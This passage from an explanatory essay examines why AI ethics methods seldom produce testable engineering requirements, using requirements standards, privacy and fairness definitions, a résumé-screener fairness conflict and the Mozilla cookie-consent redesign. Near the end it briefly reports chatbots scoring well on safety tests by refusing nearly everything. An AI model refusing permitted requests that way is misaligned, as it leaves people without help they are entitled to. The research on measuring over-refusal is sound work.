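# Why ethics methods used at the design stage of AI rarely produce testable engineering requirements

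## What a testable requirement is, and the four kinds of ethics method

Design-stage ethics methods are procedures that AI developers follow to find and address ethical problems while a system is still easy to change. A team might interview the people a product will affect, fill in a checklist, write an assessment of likely harms, or argue that the product is safe enough to release. Companies and governments have promoted such methods since about 2018. Engineers build software to written requirements and check it against them before accepting it, and a common complaint is that the results of ethics work seldom appear in those requirements. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, write that most industry efforts on fairness rely on informal practices such as checklists and team discussions, with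 little systematic specification. Whether the complaint is right depends largely on what counts as a requirement and what it takes to test one.

### From a need to a requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering*, is the main international reference for requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and recording what a system has to do. The current edition, published in 2018 and confirmed in April 2025, defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions".

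*System Requirements Definition*, an entry by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan in an online handbook of systems engineering, uses a coffee maker to show the step from need to requirement. The user needs the machine to stop heating the water once it reaches the chosen temperature. The matching requirement, written from the builder's side, is that the heating function shall switch off when the water reaches the brew temperature the user selected. A further requirement sets the two temperature options at 96°C and 100°C, each plus or minus two degrees, and a note explains that these numbers come from consumer research and safety regulations. NASA, the US space agency, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals.

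The standard lists nine characteristics of a good individual requirement, including that it is necessary, feasible, unambiguous and verifiable. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the standard as saying that a requirement is verifiable if an accepted method (inspection, analysis, demonstration or test) can confirm it. *UOOR* (Naumcheva, Ebersold and colleagues, 2025) found little guidance in the standard on how to write such a requirement, beyond the remark that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable".

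Other definitions also address the cost of verification and who judges it. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) cites an IEEE standard under which a requirement is verifiable if there is a finite, cost-effective procedure for determining whether the system meets it. The paper objects that the standard would count even a vague requirement as verifiable, though it remains unclear on what basis, which is a good reason to require a written procedure. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), in its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), asks for wording that allows verification "to the approving authority's satisfaction".

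Together, these give a workable definition. A requirement is testable if a stated, affordable procedure can show whether the system meets it.

A requirement can be testable without being numerical. The coffee maker must also refuse to brew when its container is missing, and anyone with the machine can check that in half a minute. Many ethical demands have the same yes-or-no form, such as a rule that a chatbot identify itself as a machine at the start of every conversation. Showing that a system meets a requirement also doesn't require proof beyond doubt. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* points out that, for most requirements, testing establishes satisfaction only in the instances tested. The approving authority therefore has to decide how many instances are enough.

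### The parts, and one sentence rewritten

Practitioners make a requirement testable by attaching a fit criterion, a measurement that shows whether a delivered solution meets the requirement. The standard example, from O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter of the handbook *Mastering the Requirements Process*, is a delivery of rope. A tester cannot check whether the rope is "of a suitable size", but can check with a tape measure whether it is two centimetres in diameter and two metres long.

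For software, the criterion usually has to specify five things: the object under test, the quantity to measure, the acceptance threshold (the value the measurement must reach), the conditions, and the procedure. A requirement for a website where patients book hospital appointments might read, "The system shall respond quickly."

"The system" could mean the web page, the hospital's server, or everything between the server and a patient's phone on a bad connection. The hospital controls only some of that, so the object becomes the appointment search service. "Respond" is also vague, because showing a loading icon could count as a response. The quantity becomes the time between the service receiving a query and returning the complete list of results.

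"Quickly" appears in the list of unverifiable terms that NASA gives its engineers, along with "easy", "adequate", "appropriate" and, perhaps surprisingly, "safe". An acceptance threshold replaces it: two seconds or less, for at least 95% of queries. The percentage is there because INCOSE advises against absolutes such as "always", which one slow query in a million would violate. Then come the conditions, because any site is fast at four in the morning. Let there be 500 patients searching at once, on the servers the hospital will really use. Finally the procedure: testers replay 10,000 recorded queries under that load and read the times from the server's log. The result is longer and duller than the original:

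> With 500 users searching at once on the production servers, the appointment search service shall return the complete list of results within 2 seconds of receiving a query, for at least 95% of queries. *Test: replay 10,000 recorded queries under this load and calculate the percentage from the server log.*

Two engineers running this test independently would very probably agree on the outcome. The test usually accompanies the requirement, as it does here. Katz and colleagues recommend setting the success criteria when the requirement is first written, partly because doing so exposes bad wording.

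The rewritten requirement still depends on judgement, such as the choice of two seconds over four, but other people can now see that judgement in the numbers and dispute it. NASA's checklist includes a useful question for such choices: what is the worst that could happen if the tolerance doubled or tripled? If patients would not notice, the threshold is too strict. If callers in distress would give up and go without an appointment, that is a reason for the threshold and should be recorded.

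Ordinary software projects often fall short of this standard. Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% did not know ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. In their own study of ten practitioners, mostly from small and medium-sized firms in Thailand, every participant reported trouble with ambiguous requirements, and none used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review them. One of their examples of a badly written requirement is "Ability for the user to send, receive, and delete e-mail and attachments". It has no subject, combines six capabilities, and gives no observable condition for acceptance. Because requirements unrelated to ethics can also be this vague, a fair assessment of ethics methods should compare their results with the requirements engineers write for speed or storage when they try to make them testable.

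### Verification, validation and traceability

A system can meet all its requirements and still be the wrong system, so engineers separate verification from validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether meeting those requirements gives people what they need. NASA describes verification as showing that a product "is built right" and validation as showing that it is the "right product".

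Suppose the makers of a fitness app want its users to decide for themselves whether to share their location. They write two requirements: the app shall display a privacy notice before it collects any location data, and it shall begin collecting only after the user taps "Agree". Testers install the app on fifty phones. The notice appears on every phone, and none sends a location before the tap, so the app passes verification. A researcher then asks a hundred users what they agreed to, and eighty don't know that the app records where they live. The app fails validation because most of these users did not make an informed decision, even though both requirements were testable and the engineers implemented them correctly.

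(Standards writers also use the phrase "requirements verification" for a check that the sentences themselves are well formed. That check can take place before there is any system to examine.)

Much ethics work is part of validation. Asking who will use a product, who it could harm and what those people care about helps a team find out whether it has the right requirements. This may be valuable even when it adds no requirement. But the app's users benefit from the researcher's discovery only if the team changes the notice. One way to make that change last is to set a requirement with a better test, such as how many users can afterwards state what the app records.

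Traceability connects the two checks by recording a link from each requirement back to its reason and forward to its test. A reviewer of the fitness app could follow the notice requirement back to "users make an informed decision" and forward to "notice appears on fifty phones", and see that the test does not show whether users make an informed decision. When a reason changes, for example because of a new law, the team can also use these links to find the requirements and tests that depend on it.

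Keeping these links is tedious, and Naumcheva and colleagues cite survey evidence that only 40% of software projects practise traceability. They report that even in regulated fields such as healthcare, teams often create the links at the end of the work and leave them incomplete or wrong. Links created that late cannot have guided the design, though they can satisfy an auditor.

### Goals that a system never completely meets

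Security, usability and privacy are harder to measure than response time, and requirements engineers were debating how to handle them long before AI ethics became a concern. In the 1990s John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and colleagues at the University of Toronto developed a way of reasoning about such aims, which became known as softgoals. A softgoal is a goal that a system can meet well enough but never completely. The work of securing the hospital's booking site, for example, is never finished. The Toronto group borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisfice" for achieving a softgoal, meaning that designers look for a solution that is good enough, given everything else they want.

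An engineer draws the softgoal at the top of a diagram and breaks it into narrower ones, so security might become confidentiality of records and protection against tampering. The engineer then adds concrete design choices below these and marks each connecting line to show whether the choice helps or hurts. Encrypting the stored records, for example, helps confidentiality but may hurt response time. An engineer can check each design choice, such as whether the records are encrypted, but whether the choices together do enough for security remains a matter of judgement.

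Some would not count an aim of this kind as a requirement. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* argues that a requirement must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show that the system fails it. On this view, a statement that no observation could contradict is not a requirement, even if the customer insists on it. *The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019) is more permissive. It separates what a requirement is from what makes one good, and treats verifiability as advice for students, such as specifying "one millisecond or less" for a database query rather than "in real time". Standards bodies have tended to favour numbers. ISO/IEC 25030, which Bøegh (2008) presents in *A New Standard for Quality Requirements*, suggests specifying software quality as measures with target values.

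The softgoal seems to describe a value such as privacy more accurately, because people can always protect privacy a little further and must weigh it against other things. It also allows strict testing lower down the diagram. Its practical weakness is that it does not require a team to draw the lower half, and a tester has nothing to test if the document stops at "the system should respect privacy."

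### Principles, and the methods that followed them

Statements of that kind multiplied between about 2018 and 2020, when companies, governments and international bodies published sets of principles for AI. By 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had found 84 such documents, which tended to converge on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles in the typical style, under which AI systems should be safe, function appropriately and not pose unreasonable safety risks. "Safe" and "appropriate" are both on NASA's list of unverifiable terms. That is hardly a fault in a declaration by governments, which were setting goals and wrote "should". But developers could not learn from the declarations what to do differently at work, and demand grew for methods that would help.

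Turning principles into requirements can also produce requirements that apply to something other than the AI system, such as its documentation or the team building it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) analysed 26 AI ethics guidelines, along with documentation frameworks and published model cards, which are short descriptions that accompany an AI model. It derived 43 requirements for a model's documentation, most of which begin with "explain", as in "Explain measures for protecting privacy of data subjects". A reviewer can check that the explanation is there, so the requirement is testable in a limited sense, but a developer could fully comply by describing very weak protection. The test applies to the document rather than the model, which is reasonable because the study was about documentation. NASA's checklist makes a similar distinction between personnel requirements,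 which apply to a responsible party, and product requirements, which apply to the product. "The team shall consult patients" is a personnel requirement. It may be excellent advice, and an auditor can confirm that the consultation took place, but testing the booking site can't.

Four kinds of method are in common use at the design stage, and they leave different papers behind.

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design (VSD) from the 1990s onwards. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical study of the values a technology affects, where a value is something people think is worth protecting or promoting. VSD does not prescribe a single document, but a project typically produces an analysis of the people affected and the values at stake, and sometimes a prototype designed with them in mind.

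An ethics checklist is a list of questions or actions that a team goes through to find ethical problems in a system. A well-known example is the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, from 2020. The output is the completed list, with any answers and comments the team wrote.

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and what its makers or users will do about it. It is modelled on older assessments of environmental damage and risks to personal data. It produces a report, normally with a list of planned measures. A regulator or the public may or may not see the report.

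A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways wrote them long before AI companies did. The document breaks one large safety claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, such as test results or analyses.

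## Why a value does not tell an engineer what to test

All four kinds of method begin with values, and the complaint that their results seldom lead to tests rests on a general argument about values with four premises. First, values are general, and people dispute what they mean. Second, nobody can deduce a design requirement from a value, so somebody has to exercise judgement. Third, the quantity an engineer can measure may not capture the value it stands for. Fourth, several sensible measures of one value may conflict, so that no system satisfies them all. If these premises hold, a team that writes "the system should be fair" has not yet settled what to test. The premises do not rule out settling it, and most replies to the argument start from this point.

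### Three meanings of privacy

Privacy is an unclear aim for a designer because it has several meanings. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, finds at least three conceptions of it in the moral and legal literature. The first is secrecy, which means that other people do not know the information. The second is control, which means that people decide what to share, with whom and for what purpose. The third is contextual integrity, which means that information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, most people think it is appropriate for their doctor to see their medical data, but not for their employer to see it.

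Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, applies the three conceptions of privacy to a health app. A team that treats privacy as secrecy will collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after some time. If the team treats privacy as control, it may collect much more data, but it needs a screen where users grant and withdraw permissions and a database that records their choices. For contextual integrity, the team has to find out which norms govern the sharing of medical data and build them into the app's data flows.

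The tests also differ. For secrecy, a tester looks for data the app does not need or has kept too long. For control, the tester withdraws a permission and checks whether the data stops flowing. For contextual integrity, the tester tries to send a record to an employer. An app that stores someone's entire medical history with their free and informed permission would pass the test for control but fail the one for secrecy.

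Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that fairness is "essentially contested", a philosophical term for a concept whose proper interpretation is disputed even among people who understand it well. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, while group fairness requires it to treat groups similarly. A system can satisfy a definition of group fairness and still harm individual members of those groups. Individual fairness also leaves much unsettled, because people disagree about which people are similar.

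The problem is common in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, with "harmlessness" as one example.

A team can deal with this by choosing a meaning and writing it down. Jacobs and Wallach note that some traditions in social science require everyone to agree on one meaning before measurement begins, while others only ask researchers to state which meaning they are using. They prefer the second approach because it is more practical. People can also agree on a requirement without agreeing on the value behind it. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Someone who thinks of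 privacy as secrecy and someone who thinks of it as control could both accept that the health app must delete a record when the patient asks.

A contested value still seems testable, but the word "privacy" in a list of principles leaves the choice of what it means to whoever writes the requirement, who may not notice making it. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) quotes a case from the ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. Designers of a hospital records system, told to protect privacy, might restrict each field of data to authorised staff. A critic who thinks of privacy as control would have given only the patient access by default.

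### From animal welfare to square centimetres

Once the team has settled on what a value means, it still has to turn that meaning into a requirement. Van de Poel described a way to do this in a 2013 chapter, which *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023) summarises. His example is the battery cage for laying hens. Its original requirements concerned economic efficiency, such as the number of eggs per hen and the feed needed to produce them. Critics objected that the cages neglected animal welfare, and regulators then had to decide what a cage must provide for the hens' welfare.

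They drew on ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural surroundings. Ethologists had worked out that hens need to move about, lay in a nest, scratch, take dust baths and rest on a perch. Governments turned these needs into figures. Van de Poel arranges the result in three levels, which he calls a values hierarchy.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Animal welfare |
| Norm | A hen should have enough living space |
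| Design requirement | At least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of at least 40 cm over at least 65% of the area |

Two relations connect the levels. Each step down the table is a "specification", which adds content suited to a particular context. Each item also exists "for the sake of" the one above it. The cage has 450 cm² per hen for the sake of living space, and living space is there for the sake of welfare. The second relation runs only upward, since nobody promotes animal welfare for the sake of 450 cm². Like a traceability link, it gives the reason for a requirement. But a good value does not automatically justify the figure at the bottom, because the justification depends on how well someone carried out each step in between.

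Those steps are not deductive. Logic alone does not take an engineer from "a hen should have enough living space" to 450 cm² rather than 600. Van de Poel holds that people can often reasonably defend more than one specification, but he offers criteria for a good one. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be a sufficient response. If the value is welfare, "hens should lay more eggs" is an inappropriate norm. "Hens should have enough space" is appropriate but insufficient on its own, since a roomy cage may have no perch. A requirement must be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at or how to achieve that aim.

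Compassion in World Farming's *position note on enriched cages* (2024) cites research on the area a hen takes up: 670 cm² to stand, 1,190 to dust-bathe and 1,316 to turn around, with estimates of 1,693 and 2,841 for flapping its wings. The 450 cm² in the example is about two-thirds of what a standing hen occupies. Even the later "enriched" cages, with nests and perches, offer only 750 cm². These figures may overstate the shortfall, because the source is a campaign group and hens in a shared cage can use one another's space. Still, 450 cm² looks more like a compromise with the cost of producing eggs than an interpretation of "enough". An inspector can verify the floor area with a tape measure, but a cage that meets the requirement may still fail validation.

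The Delft institute's article on a lecture by Van de Poel adds two criticisms. It first proposes adding a fourth level to the hierarchy, between value and norm, where designers settle what the value means. If regulators had understood animal welfare as how hens feel, they might have measured stress and arrived at different norms. The second criticism came from an audience member, who asked whether someone who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach, which begins once somebody has decided what to build, does not cover it.

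This premise proves less than it first seems to, because nobody deduces ordinary requirements either. The coffee maker's temperatures and the hospital's two-second limit also rested on research and judgement, and that gap in the logic did not make them untestable.

The two cases differ mainly in how much is known and who suffers from a poor guess. A manufacturer can ask coffee drinkers what they like, and loses sales if it chooses badly. A poor specification of hen welfare harms the hens, who are not the customers. Specifying their welfare took a long time and a whole branch of science, and a software team working on "dignity" or "autonomy" may have neither the time nor a comparable science. Van de Poel claims only that the hierarchy makes the judgements explicit, so that people who disagree can find out whether they differ over the meaning of the value, a norm or a number.

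### Costs in place of needs

A requirement may also give a precise figure for the wrong quantity. Social scientists use "construct" for something, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, that they cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used for it.

Some American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complex conditions and use software to pick out those with the greatest need. Because need is hard to measure, many developers trained their models to predict the future cost of care instead. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were low relative to their needs, and only 18% of the patients the model identified for the programme were Black. Even strict tests of how accurately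 the model predicted costs would not have revealed this fault.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to represent. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which can be used to check for a mismatch between the measurement and the concept.

| Aspect | What to check | An example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | An experienced teacher scores 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
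| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrests stand in for crimes, although some arrests are false and some crimes lead to none |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | A teacher gets a low score despite excellent reviews from colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other concept? | Predicted care needs correlate strongly with race, in an unexpected direction |
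| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Measured by income, wealthy students have low status but unusually good health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers narrow their lessons to what the test covers |

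None of these checks gives a final yes or no because, as Jacobs and Wallach argue, validity is a matter of degree. A team still has to decide how much evidence is enough, just as it has to decide how many instances to test.

Generative AI makes the work harder because its developers want to measure things like whether a chatbot's text is demeaning. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide such measurement into four levels. The background concept covers everything people mean by "demeaning". The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the idea to something observable. A measurement instrument, such as a classifier or a guide for human annotators, applies that definition, and the measurements are the resulting numbers.

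In a worked example from Wallach and colleagues, the team first chooses which social groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then lists patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and counts how often each occurs. A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs. People with disabilities might point out that it also omits describing them as "inspirational". They can spot these gaps without knowing machine learning because the definition is separate from the code. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the measuring instrument, so only specialists can see what it measures.

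Recent studies suggest this happens often. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, examined how much the choice of instrument matters, using five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all came from AI providers' usage policies. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, which is the judging model together with its instructions and scale. They then collected answers from 13 open models and had every scorer judge the answers to every set of prompts.

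For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The scorer with the highest figure counted almost anything that resembled an answer, and the one with the lowest looked for specific harmful details. Under a requirement that no more than 20% of responses to these prompts be unsafe, the models would on average pass with one scorer and fail with the other four. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

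Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't tell us. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models, so an acceptance threshold on it could be largely a test of reasoning.

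Someone who favours testing can reply that every measure is a stand-in, even a booking site's response time, and that people can find and repair a bad one. Obermeyer's team, for example, found the fault in the healthcare model using checks much like those in the table. *ASSERT* (2026) describes an auditing process that tries to build in such checks by requiring auditors to declare the concept, the population and the instruments before they interpret an estimate.

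The reply is a good one, but Jacobs and Wallach admit that checking validity can be slow, and Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. A testable requirement needs a procedure that the team can carry out, and a small team may have the resources to take a measurement but not to gather evidence that it measures the right thing.

### A résumé screener that is fair by one measure

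The last premise concerns measures that are each reasonable but cannot all be met at once. Suppose an employer uses software to screen résumés from two groups of 100 applicants each. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. In both groups, the software accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
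| Unqualified applicants accepted | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Total selected | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The screener is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because qualified people have the same chance of being selected in either group, and so do unqualified people. The employer's lawyer might look at selection rates instead. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's hiring audits use a similar ratio. The screener's ratio is 24 divided by 45, or 0.53, well below the guideline. A hiring manager may notice that a third of the people selected from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth of those from group A. Selection is therefore weaker evidence that someone from group B is qualified,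 which gives the manager a reason to trust B's candidates less.

The developers could try to repair one measure at a time, but each repair would make another measure worse. They could reach the four-fifths ratio by selecting 36 people from B, but B has only 20 qualified applicants, so at least 16 of those selected would be unqualified, and the share of qualified people among those selected from B would fall to 56% at best. They could instead reach the ratio by cutting the number selected from A to 30, but this would reject at least 20 of A's 50 qualified applicants, or at least 40%, against 20% in B. Or they could raise the share of qualified people among those selected from B to 89%, the same as in A, by accepting two unqualified people from B instead of eight. Unqualified applicants from A would then be four times as likely to be selected as those from B, and the selection ratio would drop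 to 0.40.

Better programming would not remove the conflict between error rates and the meaning of selection. The reason is in a formula from Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, also print:

> FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people the screener accepts. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people it rejects. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of accepted people who are qualified, and p is the share of the whole group who are qualified. The right-hand side is 1 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 10% for group A and 1/4 × 1/2 × 0.8 = 10% for group B. The first factor depends only on the group. If it differs between two groups with the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs must differ too, unless the screener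 accepts no unqualified people or no qualified ones.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general result for systems that give each person a probability. It sets three conditions. First, scores must be accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the property being predicted. Second, people who have the property must receive the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must be true of people who lack it. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the property is equally common in both groups. The result holds for any method of scoring, including human judgement.

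The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists led by Julia Angwin showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and that putting this disagreement in mathematical terms hid it from the people it affected.

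Bell and colleagues think that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from the theorem, because it concerns exact equality, while practitioners would often accept a difference of two, five or even ten percentage points. They found, analytically and in experiments on five real datasets, that many models can satisfy several measures at once within such tolerances, even when the groups differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal groups, but these approximations can be loose enough to be useful in practice.

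Suppose a better version of the résumé screener still accepts 40 qualified applicants from A and 16 from B, but only three unqualified applicants from A and two from B. The false positive rates become 6% and 2.5%, and the shares of selected people who are qualified become 93% and 89%. With a tolerance of five points, the screener now passes on both error rates and on this share. Bell and colleagues are right about these three measures, provided someone can build software that accurate. But the selection ratio, which is not one of the three, has fallen to 0.42, so making the screener more accurate has moved it further below the guideline.

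*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proposes another way to resolve the conflict between fairness criteria. It first equalises error rates by randomising some decisions, then removes the remaining conflict by changing the stakes of the classification, given that people adjust their behaviour in response. This may help a government designing a policy, but the developer of a résumé screener seldom controls the stakes, such as what the job pays.

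A simpler objection is that engineers face conflicting requirements all the time. Van de Poel mentions cars, where a lighter body saves fuel but leaves less room for safety features such as airbags. Designers can weigh the values against each other, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently or invent something that avoids the conflict. Each fairness measure in the example is testable, and an employer could write any of them into a contract, but the word "fair" does not determine which one to choose.

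The example also assumes that someone knows which applicants are qualified. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers a hiring tool that measures employee quality by average salary over the past three years. If past employers underpaid people in group B, the count of 20 qualified applicants may be wrong, and the error would affect every percentage in the table.

### Safety and usability were vague too

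Engineers can reply that "safe" and "easy" are as vague as "fair", yet people test safety and usability every day. They replace each word with narrower questions, such as whether a saw stops when someone opens its guard, or how many patients can book an appointment without help. Wallach and colleagues add that social scientists have been measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. On this view, fairness and privacy are just at an earlier stage of the same process.

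Evidence from AI supports this for some harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks for the same kind of harm ranked models similarly when the harm was concrete, such as fraud or adult content, but not when it involved privacy, political campaigning or hate. Scorers with strict thresholds and explicit instructions also gave more consistent results across different sets of prompts. Consistency is only part of what a test needs, though, because a scorer that looks for specific harmful details could miss a cruel remark every time.

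Researchers have made progress of the kind predicted in the reply by turning one vague aim into two measurable ones. A chatbot can do well on a test of refusing harmful requests by refusing nearly everything, so researchers created separate benchmarks for excessive refusal. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on one kind of benchmark tended to do worse on the other, and that a leading benchmark for excessive refusal behaved like a measure of that concept. They also found only weak agreement among many other safety benchmarks, including those for bias. Their explanation is consistent with both sides of the argument, since the measures may be poor or the concepts may have several parts that do not vary together.

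Such progress does not last automatically. Van de Poel notes that safety for a vessel made of plastics and composites needs a quite different specification from safety for a steel one. This progress also doesn't help much with the résumé screener, where everyone already has exact definitions and their exactness exposes the conflict. In safety engineering, a regulator often settles such matters by fixing a threshold. The four-fifths guideline has done something similar in American hiring for decades, but its future now depends on a legal argument about discrimination. In June 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on unintentional discrimination are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service). The commission has sent a proposal to withdraw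 its hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If they are withdrawn, an engineer could still calculate the ratio of 0.53 but would need another source for the threshold.

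## Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design (VSD) aims to cover the whole process of turning a value into a working technology. It emerged in the 1990s, when computers were spreading rapidly and, according to *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, people saw a need for a design approach that considered values and social context throughout. In 1997 Batya Friedman published an edited book on agency, privacy and bias in computer systems. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods, from interviews to sketching, for VSD's three kinds of investigation.

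### The three investigations

A conceptual investigation identifies the people a technology affects and clarifies what the values at stake mean. An empirical investigation studies those people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. A technical investigation examines the technology itself to find out how an existing design supports or undermines a value, or to create a better design. Teams may begin with any of the three and are supposed to repeat them, so that a finding in one can change the others.

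Friedman's research on privacy in public places included conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Her team pointed a web camera at a public plaza and displayed the images on large screens in university offices. VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, such as the office workers who watched the screens, from indirect stakeholders, such as the people who crossed the plaza and never used the system. The team defined privacy as a person's claim to determine what information about them reaches others, which is close to what Van de Poel calls control. The researchers interviewed people in the United States and later in Sweden, and they classified the answers with a 36-page manual that defined each category. The technical work was the camera and screens, which gave people a real system to react to.

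Other researchers can read and dispute that definition of privacy, which they can't do with the definitions behind many AI benchmarks. But the manual measures what people think about the camera, so an engineer would still have to decide, for example, how blurred a face in the plaza must be.

### Informed consent in the Mozilla browser

The best-known case that led to a working feature involves cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. A cookie can keep someone logged in, and it can also help a company track them from site to site. In the 1990s, most users had little idea this was happening.

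Friedman and her colleagues began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent. They divided "informed" into disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" into voluntariness, competence and agreement. They also required that requests for consent not burden people unduly. The tests in the last column of the table below are illustrations and were not part of the project.

| Element | What it asks for | A possible test |
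|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People receive accurate information about what the cookie does | Compare the notice with the data the browser sends |
| Comprehension | They understand the information | Ask users what the website will remember about them |
| Voluntariness | Nobody pressures or manipulates them | Compare their choices with choices made under a neutral design |
| Competence | They are capable of making the decision | A browser can check very little, except perhaps a stated age |
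| Agreement | They have a clear chance to accept or refuse | Refuse a cookie, then look for it on the computer |
| Low burden | Consent does not take undue time or attention | Count the interruptions in an hour of browsing |

A technical investigation of existing browsers came next. In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten examined five years of changes to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. They found that the handling of consent had improved but serious problems remained. They specified six of these problems and proposed remedies.

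In 2002 Friedman, Howe and Felten reported a redesign of the open-source browser Mozilla. Their plug-in kept information about cookies easy to access while the user browsed and let the user manage cookies when they mattered.

A tester could check both features in an afternoon by loading a page that sets a cookie, seeing whether the information appears and trying to remove the cookie. Testing comprehension takes more work, because someone has to recruit users and decide how many must understand. But the project included comprehension in its criteria from the start, so a notice that everybody saw and few people understood, like the one in the fitness app, would have failed.

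Voluntariness looks like the hardest element to test, apart from competence, but a recent experiment suggests a way. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw. When the design did not steer them, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When a banner placed some options behind extra clicks, people shifted strongly towards the options that were easier to reach. The study's purpose was to measure consumer welfare, but a browser team could borrow the design for a requirement:

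> The share of users who accept all cookies shall differ by no more than five percentage points between the delivered banner and a neutral banner. *Test: randomly show each banner to 5,000 users. On the neutral banner, accepting and refusing each take one click.*

The choice of five points is a judgement, and a banner that confuses everyone equally could pass this test. Even so, the requirement would catch a common form of manipulation, and it follows from an element that VSD researchers identified more than twenty years ago.

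### Value dams and flows

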